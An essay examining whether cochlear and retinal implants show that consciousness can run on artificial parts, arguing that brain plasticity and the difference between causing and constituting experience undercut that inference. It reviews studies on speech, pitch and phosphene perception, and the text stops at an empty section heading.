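# Brain plasticity and what neuroprostheses show about the substrate of consciousness

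## What is a neuroprosthesis supposed to show about what consciousness needs?

A neuroprosthesis is a device that exchanges electrical signals with the nervous system to replace a lost function. The best-known kind, the cochlear implant, lets many deaf people follow speech, and other implants give some blind people a rough form of sight. These implants interest philosophers because they put metal and silicon into a pathway that leads to conscious hearing or seeing, and the person then hears or sees something. This may seem to show that consciousness does not depend on living tissue.

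Plasticity, which is lasting change in the connections or responses of nerve cells through experience, injury or learning, complicates that conclusion. People often perceive better after months with an implant than they did at switch-on, the first activation, which usually comes some weeks after surgery. They improve partly because the brain learns the device's signals. By the time an implant works well, the brain has changed too, so it is not obvious whether the person's perception is due to the implant or to the changes in the brain.

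The substrate of a mental process is the physical material and machinery in which it takes place. Its realizer is the physical process that constitutes the mental state, as opposed to an earlier event that causes it. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. The standard example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, is pain. Injury causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is hurt, a desire for relief, and behaviour such as crying out. For a functionalist, any internal state with those causes and effects is pain. If functionalism is right, relevantly different physical processes could constitute the same kind of mental state. Philosophers call this multiple realization.

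Substrate independence is the claim that the same conscious states could occur in a different material, such as silicon. Substrate flexibility is the more cautious claim that they could occur in some other materials, though perhaps not in silicon. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the opposing view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

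### What the implants replace

A cochlear implant replaces the hair cells of the inner ear, which turn vibration into nerve impulses. A hearing aid only makes sound louder, so it doesn't help when too many of these cells have died. The implant's processor, worn behind the ear, converts sound into electrical pulses, and a wire carries them to electrodes in the cochlea (the spiral organ that houses the hair cells). The electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve, and everything from that nerve inward is still the person's own tissue. For patients with no working auditory nerve, surgeons can place electrodes in the brainstem or midbrain, but these patients do not develop hearing as well, according to *Ethical and social aspects of neural prosthetics* (Glannon, 2021).

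A retinal implant replaces photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, which die in diseases such as retinitis pigmentosa and age-related macular degeneration. These diseases spare much of the inner retina, where several layers of nerve cells process the image and pass it to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. The implant stimulates the surviving cells, so its signal enters at the inner retina. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* (Shah, Pathuri and colleagues, 2026) describes two main designs. Argus II, the first commercial retinal prosthesis in the United States, sent a camera's picture to electrodes on the inner surface of the retina. The newer PRIMA sits underneath the retina and turns near-infrared patterns, projected from a pair of glasses, into electric current. The resulting sight is coarse. The best acuity the review lists is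 20/1260 for Argus II and 20/460 for PRIMA. A person with 20/460 vision has to be 20 feet from a letter to read it, while someone with normal sight can read it from 460 feet.

A cortical visual implant substitutes for the retina, the optic nerve and the relay station in the thalamus. Surgeons place an array of electrodes in the visual cortex at the back of the brain, usually in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. The device turns images into patterns of stimulation, and the person sees phosphenes, which are spots or shapes of light. The implant works only if enough cortical neurons have survived, and Glannon notes that recipients need training before they can make out a scene from phosphenes.

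So even the implant that reaches furthest into the brain supplies the cortex with input and doesn't replace any of it. The neural engineer Bamford observed in *A Framework for Approaches to Transfer of a Mind's Substrate* (2012) that existing prostheses mostly act as an input to the nervous system or an output from it. The clearest exceptions in that survey are two experiments on rats. In one, from 2011, a device recorded from one area of the hippocampus (a region involved in memory), transformed the signal, and stimulated the next area, which let the rat perform a memory task while a drug blocked the natural connection. In the other, a synthetic circuit bypassed a small part of the cerebellum, and an anaesthetised rat acquired a conditioned response. Both devices took over an internal brain function within a narrow laboratory task, but the experiments concerned memory formation and didn't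 measure what the animals consciously perceived.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the inference from implants to consciousness looks like this:

1. An artificial part has replaced part of a pathway on which conscious perception depends.
2. The person perceives again.
3. The rest of the system is unchanged, so the restoration is due to the part.
4. So artificial parts can carry conscious function.

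It is hard to deny that the person perceives again, though not necessarily in the same way as before. In *Homo Prostheticus*, an essay in the bioethics journal Dignitas, a parent recalls saying "I love you" to a daughter who had gradually gone deaf in her twenties, moments after her cochlear implant was activated. She answered, "You sound like a glockenspiel!"

Adaptation undermines the third premise, that an implant is a clean experiment in which only one thing changes and the result is due to that change. Over the months in which a person's hearing or sight improves, the nervous system beyond the electrodes is also changing, and clinicians may be adjusting the device settings, the rules that turn sound or images into stimulation of particular electrodes. Each of these is a confound, a factor that changes along with the one being tested and could explain the result instead. The brain's part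 in this is more than a minor correction. Shah and colleagues list the brain's capacity to adapt alongside device performance as a condition of functional vision for every type of visual implant they cover.

Philosophers of neuroscience, including Datteri (2009) and Craver (2010), have raised a version of this problem about laboratories that use implants to study how brain circuits work. The device induces plastic changes in the circuits, so what a researcher learns about the brain with an implant may not hold for the brain without one. Datteri proposed a "no-plasticity constraint" on such experiments. Chirimuuta, in *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain*, considers the worry reasonable but objects that the constraint would also rule out numerous other experimental methods. This assessment seems right, and it carries over to consciousness. Implants can still provide evidence when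 the brain changes, but researchers can't credit the whole restoration to the device without further work.

The confound is also weaker just after activation. The daughter made the glockenspiel remark moments after the device was switched on, before her brain had time to learn the new signal, so months of adaptation cannot explain what she heard. But she already had about two decades of ordinary hearing, which a person deaf from birth would not have. A defender of the third premise could use only the evidence from the day of activation and make a much weaker claim, that the device supplies from the start a signal from which a brain already experienced in hearing can produce some conscious sound.

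The first premise would be flawed even if the brain never changed, because "depends on" covers two different relations. A lamp's glow depends on its switch, which only causes it, and on its filament, where it takes place. The lamp still lights with a switch made of some new material, but that doesn't show which materials can glow. Similarly, an artificial part might restore an experience by causing it, or it might be part of what the experience consists in. Only the second would show that consciousness can have an artificial realizer.

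Neuroscientists have a related distinction. Koch and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, define such a correlate as the minimum neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for any one specific conscious experience. The same review separates the correlates from background conditions, the factors that enable consciousness. It also treats the experience of a face as having one neural substrate whether the person sees, dreams or imagines the face. A dreamer's eyes are shut. If the dream and the sight share their substrate, then the retina's response to light is no part of it, and the retina is an earlier cause that normally sets the substrate going. (A correlate is not automatically a realizer, since two things can go together without one constituting the other. It is about as close as an experiment gets.)

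By this test, hair cells and photoreceptors seem to help cause experience without being part of what realizes it. If so, a cochlear or retinal implant replaces one cause with another, and the realizer lies somewhere in tissue the surgeon never touched. Cortical implants have the same problem. Neuroscientists disagree about whether activity in V1 is part of what realizes visual experience, but in either case the electrodes stimulate V1 rather than replace its function.

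Some philosophers would dispute that a realizer must be entirely inside the head. Wheeler (2015), in *Extended Consciousness*, and Kiverstein and Farina, in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, discuss whether the realizer of experience sometimes includes equipment outside the body. Their test case is sensory substitution, in which a device presents, for example, camera images as patterns of touch. If experience does extend in this way, an implant could be part of a realizer without replacing any cortex. Wheeler grants, however, that those who think the mind extends beyond the body face an additional difficulty with consciousness. A working implant is no evidence that they have overcome it, because the implant would work just as well if it only caused experience and was not part of the realizer.

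### Who actually argues this way?

Hardly anyone explicitly argues from neuroprostheses to a conclusion about what consciousness needs. The closest argument is about artificial limbs, in Sunday Grève and Yu's *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2023). They consider prosthetic limbs that connect with the brain in both directions, so that the user can control the limb finely and feel where it is. They assume first that the human nervous system is constitutive of human consciousness. Second, they assume that people's conscious states normally include sensory experience based in the limbs, because the nervous system extends into the limbs. Third, they assume that some amputees have such experience based in a prosthetic limb, because engineers have artificially restored the relevant parts of the nervous system. They conclude that the prosthetic limb is "partly constitutive" of the person's consciousness.

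The first assumption involves the same unstated step from causing an experience to constituting it. Sunday Grève and Yu gloss it as the claim that nervous system activity underpins everything in the human mind, but a nerve in the foot could underpin a sensation by causing it. Among the benefits of connected limbs, they list a reduction in phantom limb perception, the experience of a limb that is no longer there. This example is awkward for them, because having the experience without the limb suggests that the nerves of an intact limb ordinarily cause it and do not constitute it. A defender could reply that the cut nerves in the stump may still be active.

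They concede that the argument does not show that machines can be conscious, since some human part may be necessary and the limbs involve only the peripheral nervous system. To go further, they imagine a patient, Thesea, whose nervous system degenerates slowly over her life and who receives one implant after another. Each new part has time to integrate before the next operation, helped by therapy and her "continued neuroplasticity". They leave open how much of her nervous system surgeons would have to replace before she counted as a machine, but they believe that she could eventually become one and still be conscious. They treat plasticity only as a help to the patient and do not consider that it might also be a rival explanation of why each operation succeeds.

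Elsewhere the argument is mostly implied. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that medicine already has "functionally equivalent replacements of portions of the brain" for deafness and Parkinson's disease. This overstates the case for deafness, since a cochlear implant replaces cells in the ear. He added that he had not even touched on consciousness. The philosopher John Searle, whose review of Kurzweil's book had prompted the letter, replied that "functionally equivalent" blurs the difference between simulating a process and duplicating it. He wrote that his pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him in producing answers to sums, but not in producing the conscious thoughts that go with doing them. Searle had no objection in principle to artificial hardware with a different chemistry from neurons, so long as it duplicated the brain's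 power to cause consciousness.

Engineers tend to move from discussing implants to discussing whole brains without asking what consciousness needs. Bamford asks how far brain parts could be replaced, but explicitly sets aside whether a machine could be conscious. Slides from Carboncopies (2014), an organisation that promotes whole-brain emulation, present prostheses for single brain regions as early steps towards a "substrate-independent" mind.

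The most careful use of artificial sense organs as evidence, by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, is also the most modest. In Scientific American in January 1990, they described chips from Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology that imitated the circuitry of a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea. The chips' output was strikingly similar to that of the organs. Since the chips contained no neurochemicals, the Churchlands concluded that neurochemicals are not necessary for those results. They added that the artificial retina could not be said to see anything, because it had no artificial thalamus or cortex to send its output to. An implanted artificial retina sends its output to a biological thalamus and cortex.

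Philosophers who argue that consciousness can occur in other materials generally don't use neuroprostheses as evidence. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, says that perhaps the strongest argument for substrate independence is the thought experiment in which artificial parts replace a brain's neurons, and then argues that it has important weaknesses. Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel, in a paper that Schwitzgebel introduces in *New Paper in Draft*, argue for substrate flexibility on the grounds that sophisticated alien life is probably varied. The four-step argument is therefore a reconstruction of reasoning that many people seem to find natural but few have defended.

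### Two readings of the same learning

Suppose that the brain's learning accounts for a large share of what implant users gain. It is possible to draw opposite morals from that.

On one reading, the learning shows that the biological remainder, the part of the nervous system still working after a device is implanted, does what is essential to producing experience. A telegraph operator with months of practice hears words where a novice hears beeps, and nobody thinks the telegraph key understands anything. An implant might likewise deliver an odd and impoverished code that living tissue learns to turn into experience, in which case the amount of learning would measure how much the device left undone. This reading suits anyone who already suspects that consciousness needs biology.

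On the other reading, the learning shows how little consciousness depends on the original parts. The device produces a pattern of nerve activity that no healthy ear or eye ever produced, yet it still leads to useful perception. Functionalists have used plasticity to make a roughly similar argument. Endicott (1993), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed to the extent to which different neural structures can serve the same psychological function in one person's brain after injury, during development or when tasks change. He took this as evidence against identifying kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state. If other tissue can take over a function so readily, the tissue that used to perform it cannot have been indispensable. However, in Endicott's cases the replacement is also neural tissue, so they support the claim that particular neurons are dispensable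 but don't show whether neurons are needed at all.

Both readings also assume that the months of practice change the percept, what the person consciously perceives. Users might instead get better at working out what is in front of them from sounds or phosphenes that seem the same as on the first day. They would then be learning to use an experience, and their improvement would provide very little evidence about what the experience is made from.

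## What gets better over the months after implantation?

Suppose the woman who first heard her parent's voice as a glockenspiel says a year later that it sounds fine. Her percept may have changed, so that the voice no longer chimes. Her skill may have improved, so that she quickly picks out the words even though the voice chimes exactly as before. Or only her report may have changed, because she has grown used to the chimes and now calls them "fine" because that is how her parent sounds. These changes can happen together, and most of the tests clinicians give implant users don't separate them.

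Only a change in the percept would give the brain's learning a claim to be part of what makes the experience what it is.

### Understanding speech

People usually understand far more speech after some months with a cochlear implant than on the day of activation, and most of the gain comes early. In *Longitudinal adaptations in neural and behavioral systems following hearing restoration*, Mo, Alain and Dimitrijevic (2026) followed 19 adults with an implant in one ear, testing them at activation and after 3, 6 and 12 months. The participants were 65 years old on average and had lived with hearing loss for about 26 years. In one test, they repeated 20 sentences in quiet and 20 against the babble of ten talkers, and were scored on the words they got right. Scores in quiet rose sharply in the first three months and were higher at a year than at six months. Scores in babble rose until the sixth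 month and then levelled off.

On a harder test, participants kept improving throughout the year. They had to report three spoken digits from a loudspeaker in front of them while other digits came from the sides. The distracting digits got louder after every right answer and softer after every wrong one, until the researchers could estimate how much interference each person could cope with. Moving the distracting digits from 45 to 90 degrees to the side made no reliable difference at first, but from six months onwards participants did better with the wider separation.

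The early rise in speech scores is typical. Mo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which word and sentence scores improved fastest in the first three months and then tended to flatten out over the rest of the first two years. Purdy and Kelly (2016), in *Change in Speech Perception and Auditory Evoked Potentials over Time*, note that speech perception varies widely between users. In a scoping review, *Cochlear implantation outcomes in adults*, 82% of 480 adults who had lost their hearing in both ears after learning to speak gained more than 14 percentage points on speech tests in quiet, about 13% gained less than that or nothing, and about 5% did worse than before surgery. These figures compare hearing before and after surgery, so they combine the device's first-day benefit with any later learning. To isolate the later improvement, researchers have to test the same people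 repeatedly from switch-on, as Mo and colleagues did.

A higher speech score can't be explained only by a change in how people describe what they hear, because they are repeating more words correctly. But the words may not sound any clearer. A listener who catches "dog", "chased" and a vowel can often guess "cat" from context. Mo and colleagues favour an explanation based largely on skill. The implant's signal lacks detail and is shifted in frequency, so at first it doesn't fit well with what listeners know about how speech sounds, and working out the words takes effort. As listeners get more efficient at this, they have more attention left for following one talker and ignoring the others.

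The same participants filled in a 35-item questionnaire about life with the implant, including conversation, enjoyment of music and how tiring it was to listen. Their answers improved most in the first three months and a little more by six months, with no significant change after that. The questionnaire measures what people report, and their answers could improve because sounds became more natural, because conversation became easier or because they lowered their expectations. Questionnaire answers, speech scores and recordings of brain activity all improved together, and Mo and colleagues take this as a sign that the recordings reflect something useful to the listener. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two things that both rise over a year will correlate.

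Listeners can rely less on guesswork when the sounds are simpler. Carlyon, Guérit and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Chronic Stimulation and Stimulus Level on Temporal Processing*, sent trains of electrical pulses directly to a single electrode on the day of activation and again two and six months later. On the first day, one train had to be about 23% faster than another for listeners to tell them apart, but two months later 16% was enough. Faster pulses sound higher in pitch only up to a limit, which rose from 357 to 485 pulses a second over the same two months. There was no overall change between the second month and the sixth.

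Knowledge of language couldn't have helped anyone with this task. The most likely explanation is that the sounds had become more distinct to the listeners, although they may have learned to attend to a small difference that was audible all along. Even if the sounds did become more distinct, they didn't necessarily become more natural, since two pitches can become easier to tell apart while both still sound metallic.

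### Does the sound itself change?

People can tell more easily whether a sound has changed if they can compare it with another sound. Most people with a cochlear implant don't hear well enough in the other ear to do this, but two groups do. Hybrid users have a short electrode array, which surgeons choose to preserve the patient's remaining natural hearing, mostly for low notes. The second group is deaf in only one ear. Both groups can compare a sound heard through the implant with sounds in the other ear until they find a match. This match is the closest available measure of how the implant sounds to them, because it wouldn't change if they only got better at following conversation or began to mean something different by "normal".

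Researchers usually ask for a match in pitch, because implants tend to get pitch wrong at first. In a healthy cochlea, nerve cells near the entrance respond to high notes and cells deeper in the spiral respond to low ones. An electrode array often stops well short of the deep end, so the device has to deliver low notes to cells that used to signal higher ones. Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2022), in *Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, studied five women who were deaf in one ear and had fairly short arrays. Their deepest electrodes sat near nerve cells tuned to about 720 Hz on average, and their implants delivered speech to cells tuned between one and two octaves too high.

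Researchers tested hybrid users at stages from switch-on to five years of use and found that the pitch of an electrode often shifted during the first few years, sometimes by as much as two octaves. In *Cochlear Implant Speech Processor Frequency Allocations May Influence Pitch Perception*, Reiss and Gantz concluded that pitch may in time depend more on the implant's frequency map, the setting that assigns bands of sound to electrodes, than on the electrode's position in the cochlea. On this view, the brain learns from experience which pitch to associate with each electrode.

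At least one feature of the percept, its pitch, seems to change with learning. The best support comes from hybrid users whose frequency map changed after they had begun to adapt. The pitch they heard from their electrodes shifted again, generally in the direction that reduced the mismatch between the implant and their natural hearing, and in some people the shift reversed direction. Neither practice at matching sounds nor gradual changes in the tissue around an electrode would produce a reversal, because neither depends on which frequencies the clinician has assigned to that electrode.

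The results from people who are deaf in one ear are less clear. In *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*, Marozeau, Gnansia and colleagues (2020) played tones through the implants of ten such people, who used a pen and graphics tablet to adjust a sound in the good ear until it seemed the same. Six of them did this both 3 and 12 months after activation. When they adjusted a complex sound with 11 components, the frequencies they chose were significantly lower at 12 months, as expected if they were adapting to a signal that had started too high. When they adjusted a plain tone, some people's matches came close to the tone sent to the processor, but the matches were too inconsistent overall for a firm conclusion. One listener was largely dissatisfied with her matches, while another thought his were very close.

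One problem is that listeners may not be matching pitch. Marozeau and colleagues suspect that stimulating a different place in the cochlea changes a sound's timbre more than its pitch, so a listener trying to match pitch might match brightness instead. *Pitch Matching in Cochlear Implant Users With Single-Sided Deafness* (Adel, Nagel and colleagues, 2019) adds that pitch is hard to compare between sounds that differ in timbre, and that the range of comparison sounds can bias the result. A small drift over time in a few people's matches is therefore weak evidence, though a shift of two octaves is harder to dismiss.

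Dorman and colleagues avoided some of this by using speech and letting their five participants match much more than pitch. They played a sentence in a man's voice through the implant and then to the good ear, and asked what would have to change for the two to sound the same. They could make the voice higher, flatten its intonation, blur it or give it a metallic ring. They continued until the listener called the match very close or they had run out of things to change. They ran the test about 8 months after activation on average, and again at about 35 months.

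At the second session, all five women still needed the voice's pitch raised to match what they heard through the implant. Four also needed its resonances shifted upward, which makes a speaker sound smaller. The researchers compare the combined effect to the Munchkins in *The Wizard of Oz*. Yet four of the five now chose "normal" as one of the words for their implant's sound. After 39 months, one described it as clear, crisp, lush, normal and rich. But the altered sentence she rated 9.8 out of 10 for likeness to that sound was metallic and had lost most of its intonation. Its pitch was 80 Hz above the original recording, a man's voice averaging less than 140 Hz.

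The improvement was mainly in the women's reports. Dorman and colleagues suggest that "normal" may have come to mean "familiar", since a voice that at first didn't seem to belong to a person comes to sound like theirs after enough conversations. Greater skill doesn't explain the change in the women's descriptions, because their average score for sentences in quiet fell from 73% to 63% between the sessions. The earlier score also shows that people can understand speech well through an implant that makes it sound quite unnatural.

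Five people is a very small sample, and one of them showed the opposite change. She needed no rise in pitch or resonance at her first session but a large rise in both at her second, though she thought neither match was especially close. The timing is a more serious limitation, because the first sessions took place between about 3 and 20 months after activation, when most of the women had already passed the period in which speech scores usually climb fastest. The study would therefore have missed any shift in their percepts during the first weeks. The women did describe the sound at switch-on as worse, with words such as "chipmunk-like", but only from memory.

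Pitch can shift by octaves in hybrid users, but it hardly shifted in these women. Dorman and colleagues think plasticity may be limited when the mismatch between the frequencies and the places they stimulate is large. That can't be the whole explanation, because some hybrid users have shifted by more than the one to two octaves these women needed. Timing may also play a part, since researchers tested some of the hybrid users from the day of activation. The test sounds may matter too, because the pitch of a single electrode could settle while voices, which depend on many electrodes at once, still sounded strange.

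The clearest evidence about speech and the clearest evidence about percepts come from different kinds of patient, because Mo and colleagues excluded hybrid users and people with one good ear to avoid confounds. This makes it hard to tell whether the people whose percepts shift are the ones whose speech scores rise. Someone who hears normally on one side also has less need to learn from the implant, so it is risky to assume that everyone else's percepts stay as fixed as those of Dorman's participants.

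### What retinal implant users see

Researchers can't compare artificial percepts with those from a healthy eye in the same way, because candidates for retinal implants have lost most of their sight in both eyes. They have to ask recipients what they see. Erickson-Davis and Korzybska (2021), in *What do blind people “see” with retinal prostheses?*, did this more thoroughly than most. They interviewed 16 people in Paris and London who had received either Argus II or IRIS II, a French device that also sits on the inner surface of the retina. They also observed training sessions and spoke to therapists and to researchers at the manufacturers. The recipients had retinitis pigmentosa and had once been sighted, so they could compare what they saw through the implant with the sight they remembered.

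A few weeks after surgery, staff switch on the electrodes without the camera to find suitable levels of stimulation. One person compared what they saw to "exploding, pink popcorn". Another saw red diamonds, sometimes a cluster of them from a single electrode. The devices, however, are built on the assumption that each electrode will produce one small point of light, so that many points could make up a picture, as on an electronic scoreboard. One man could tell whether a pulse had occurred ten times out of ten. But when staff stimulated one electrode three times with the same settings, he described a large, bright set of half circles, then something smaller, dimmer and perhaps rectangular, and then small half circles.

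Others weren't sure what they were supposed to notice. People who have gone blind may still see lights and shapes, and the implant's flashes can appear among them. One man said he sometimes saw things but didn't know whether they were the flashes. The researchers call these first two days a time of significant learning, and much of it seems to be learning to recognize and describe the flashes. Therapists asked recipients whether a flash was as bright as the sun, a light bulb, a candle or a firefly, and gave them boards with cut-out shapes to feel. The French recipients mostly came to use their therapists' words. A fuller description after a week of this could mean that a person sees more, or only that they have learned which lights come from the implant and what to call them.

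Two weeks later staff turn on the camera, and with all the electrodes active the flashes become chaotic. Recipients then learn to keep their eyes in line with the camera, which is mounted between the eyebrows, and to sweep their heads from side to side, because a still image fades after a few seconds. They practise with a white ball on a black cloth, moving their heads until they can touch the ball, and then handle it to connect its shape with the flashes. Over many months they build what Erickson-Davis and Korzybska call a "lexicon of flashes". For example, a vertical signal at the edge of a pavement must be a pole, a post or a tree, and if tilting the head upwards brings a mass of small flashes, the flashes are leaves and the object is a tree.

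One woman said that with natural sight you see a car as a whole, whereas she has to piece one together like a puzzle from the bumper, bonnet and windscreen, which reflect light differently. A man the researchers counted among the more successful recipients learned to identify the lines in a visual test, but said, "It's not what you remember." He called them lines because he knew that was what they were supposed to be.

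According to Erickson-Davis and Korzybska, all the recipients and their therapists said clearly that the quality of the percept did not change, in some cases over years of use. People got better at interpreting it. If that is right, almost all the improvement was in skill, with some early improvement in how recipients described what they perceived. This fits the fact that the device remained tiring to use, even for recipients whom the companies held up as successes.

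People's memories of what flashes looked like a year or more earlier may be unreliable. Dorman's participants show that descriptions can change while the percept stays the same, and a percept might also improve so gradually that the person doesn't notice. But recipients' reports that their vision hadn't improved are worth taking seriously, because they were under pressure to say that it had. Staff had told them about neuroplasticity and encouraged them to believe that they could transform the signal with enough practice. Many were also reluctant to complain because they hoped to be considered for the next generation of implant.

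A subtler objection is that the line between percept and skill isn't sharp. When someone finally spots the dog in a picture made of black blotches, the picture looks different even though the blotches haven't moved. Some users who learn to recognise flashes as a tree may well come to see the flashes differently too. In the interviews, though, people mostly describe a more laborious process of moving their heads, collecting clues from sound and touch, and inferring what must be there. Even the case of the woman who put cars together like a puzzle isn't clear-cut, because she said it was strange at first but she had since got used to it.

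These findings come from implants on the inner surface of the retina, and they may not hold for PRIMA, which sits underneath the retina. *Bionic vision technologies* (Long, Si and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports that PRIMA users could read letters shortly after activation under suitable test conditions, though they may continue to improve with practice. The review puts their average acuity at about 20/420 without magnification. Reading a letter requires making out its shape, so reading one this early suggests that the device supplies a usable percept before much learning has taken place. The comparison with Argus II is imperfect, however, because the clinical results for PRIMA come from people with macular degeneration, whose retinas may have been in a different condition from those of Argus II users.

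PRIMA users can also magnify the image electronically, which narrows their view but helps them recognise things. Long and colleagues warn against counting this benefit as an improvement in the acuity of artificial vision itself. A user who becomes expert with the zoom has gained a skill, like someone who learns to use a magnifying glass.

Tests of everyday tasks are even less able to detect a change in the percept. Long and colleagues describe an Australian implant with 44 electrodes, placed behind the retina in the wall of the eye, whose users improved in functional vision and daily activities over 2.7 years of follow-up. This benefits them, but someone who finds a doorway more reliably may have learned where to point the camera without seeing the doorway any better.

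### What else changes besides the brain?

Even a genuine change in the percept could have a cause outside the brain, most obviously that clinicians adjusted the device. The case report *Improvement of perceived cochlear implant sound quality through individualized psychoacoustic-based frequency fitting* describes a patient with implants in both ears. The clinical team used pitch matching to choose the frequencies for each electrode, and set many of them lower than the default. The patient found that sound quality improved and enjoyed music more. Speech scores were also higher than with the default settings, but the team could not determine how much of that improvement, if any, came from the new settings, because speech understanding usually improves in the months after implantation anyway.

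Carlyon and colleagues stimulated an electrode directly, so a new frequency map could not have affected their results. But they set every stimulus to the level each listener found most comfortable. If that level rises over the months, listeners receive a stronger signal at later visits, which may be easier to judge.

The contact between electrode and tissue also changes. Long and colleagues report that the Argus II array can shift or rotate after surgery, which changes its distance from the retina and therefore the current needed to produce a flash. Scar tissue can also grow around a retinal implant and make it harder to pass current into the surviving cells. Most of these changes would probably make perception worse, so they don't explain improvement well. They could hide it, though, because if the signal deteriorated while the brain got better at processing it, a recipient might truthfully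 report no change.

People also get used to the tests, such as repeating recorded sentences in a soundproof booth. Mo and colleagues used a different part of an audiobook at each session when they recorded brain activity, but they had no comparison group and acknowledge that they can't fully separate adaptation to the implant from familiarity with the tasks.

A study under way at NYU Langone Health in New York should help separate the effect of practice from other causes of improvement. According to the trial listing reproduced by Syfrah (2025), newly implanted adults will test themselves at home about 25 times in the first three months, on simple sounds that differ in frequency or timing. Experienced users who no longer notice their understanding of speech improving will take the same tests on a similar schedule. If they improve as much as the newcomers, practice is probably responsible.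 If only the newcomers improve, practice is an unlikely explanation, but changes in settings or in the contact between electrode and tissue could still be responsible, because both are more likely in the first months of use. The researchers expect to finish in July 2027.

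## What changes in the brain, and how far can it change?

People usually explain an implant user's progress by saying that the brain learns the signal. That could mean anything from a small adjustment in the connections between nerve cells to one sense taking over brain areas that had served another. The difference matters because a takeover would mean that the brain had built something new to deal with the implant, rather than slightly adjusting what it already had.

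### Why the brain has to adapt

A cochlear implant doesn't activate the brain the way an ear does. Hight, Insanally and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct cortical encoding of acoustic and electrical cochlear stimulation*, measured the difference in ten anaesthetised rats. They laid a grid of 60 electrodes over each rat's auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound. They played pure tones to rats with normal hearing, and sent pulses through one implant electrode at a time in rats they had just deafened and implanted. Four of the rats went through both stages, so the researchers could compare tones and pulses in the same brain.

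The cortex responded about as strongly to pulses as to tones. In a healthy auditory cortex, neighbouring patches prefer neighbouring frequencies, and a coarser version of this map appeared with the implant. A computer program could work out from a single response which tone a rat had heard or, slightly less accurately, which electrode had fired. But when the researchers trained the program on a rat's responses to tones and tested it on the same rat's responses to pulses, it recovered only 1.2% of the possible information about which electrode was active. Consistent mistakes, such as always taking the third electrode for the same wrong tone, would have raised this figure. The response to the implant therefore doesn't look like a blurred copy of the response to sound.

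This result is weaker than it first appears. When the researchers trained the program on some responses to tones and tested it on others, it recovered only 2.8%, and scrambled implant data gave 2.4%. With success and chance so close, data from four rats can't show how different the two patterns are. For some of the rats, the implant stimulus was a burst of five pulses lasting about 5 milliseconds, while the tones lasted 50, and that difference alone could alter the response. Editors at the journal eLife judged the evidence solid but wanted the claim to match the precision of the measurements.

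Hight and colleagues suggest that pitch from an implant is fundamentally different from pitch heard through the ear. Experiments on anaesthetised rats can't confirm that, and the difference may be milder in people. The woman who heard a glockenspiel when her implant was switched on still knew the voice was her parent's, so some of what she had learned from ordinary hearing presumably carried over, although seeing her parent speak may have helped.

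Retinal implants have a similar problem. Caravaca-Rodriguez, Gaytan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Implications of Neural Plasticity in Retinal Prosthesis* that a healthy retina contains ON cells, which respond when a light comes on, and OFF cells, which respond when it goes off. Current implants usually stimulate both kinds together. The retina has also changed by the time a surgeon operates. As the photoreceptors die, the surviving cells form abnormal connections, and in mice with a comparable disease the retina's output cells fire more than usual even without light. The brain therefore receives an abnormal signal, and years of blindness have already altered the brain itself.

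### What "learning the signal" could mean

A listener might have an electrode that fires whenever someone pronounces an "s". On the first day she notices only a chirp, and a year later she recognises an "s". At least five kinds of change could explain the difference.

Her synapses may have changed. A synapse is a junction through which one nerve cell excites or inhibits another, and experience can strengthen or weaken it. If the electrode repeatedly activates cells when something important happens, some of their connections to cells in the auditory cortex may strengthen while others weaken. The same pulse then produces a larger or more selective response.

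She may have come to rely on different information in the signal, a change neuroscientists call reweighting. An implant loses much of the frequency detail but preserves the rise and fall of loudness fairly well. A listener who used to recognise an "s" by its frequencies might now depend more on its timing. Reweighting probably requires synapses to change too, but it only increases the influence of information that was already reaching the brain.

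Attention can act within a fraction of a second. Once she knows that the chirp matters, she can listen for it, and her brain will respond to it more strongly while she does. The only lasting change this requires is her habit of listening for it.

Expectation could also account for much of the improvement. She guesses words from their context, and over the months she learns which chirps to expect where a word contains an "s". Similarly, someone with a retinal implant who expects a doorway may need only two vertical streaks of light to find it.

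The most dramatic possible change is recruitment, in which an area that served one sense starts to serve another. After years of deafness, the auditory cortex may respond to sight or touch, and the implant's signal may have to displace those inputs.

These processes can occur together, and an increase in brain activity on a scan is compatible with nearly all of them. Recruitment differs from the others because it might require an area to do a different kind of work than it did before.

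### Synapses in the auditory cortex

Researchers can't record from inside single nerve cells in implant users, so the evidence about synapses comes from animals. Glennon and colleagues (2023), in *Locus coeruleus activity improves cochlear implant performance*, trained deafened rats to use cochlear implants. The rats earned food by poking their noses into a port when they heard a target sound and holding back when they heard others. When the researchers switched the implants off, the rats' performance fell to chance, so they weren't relying on leftover natural hearing.

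According to Hight and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Glennon's, single cells in the cortex responded erratically to the implant before training, and the inhibition they received didn't match the excitation. After training, inhibition and excitation were aligned across the implant's electrodes. Excitation makes a cell more likely to fire and inhibition makes it less likely, so aligning them should help a cell respond in a more orderly way to different electrodes.

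Glennon and colleagues also used light to activate the locus coeruleus in some of the rats. This small cluster of brainstem cells releases noradrenaline across much of the brain, and noradrenaline helps synapses change. The stimulated rats learned faster and became more accurate in the long run.

This is the most direct evidence that part of an implant user's improvement comes from the brain, because the researchers changed something in the brain without changing the implant, which studies of patients can't do. The experiment shows less clearly which process in the brain was responsible. Noradrenaline also makes an animal more alert, so the stimulated rats may have learned to pay better attention. Poking the correct port shows that a rat can tell sounds apart, but it reveals little about what they sound like to the rat.

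### Brain recordings from new cochlear implant users

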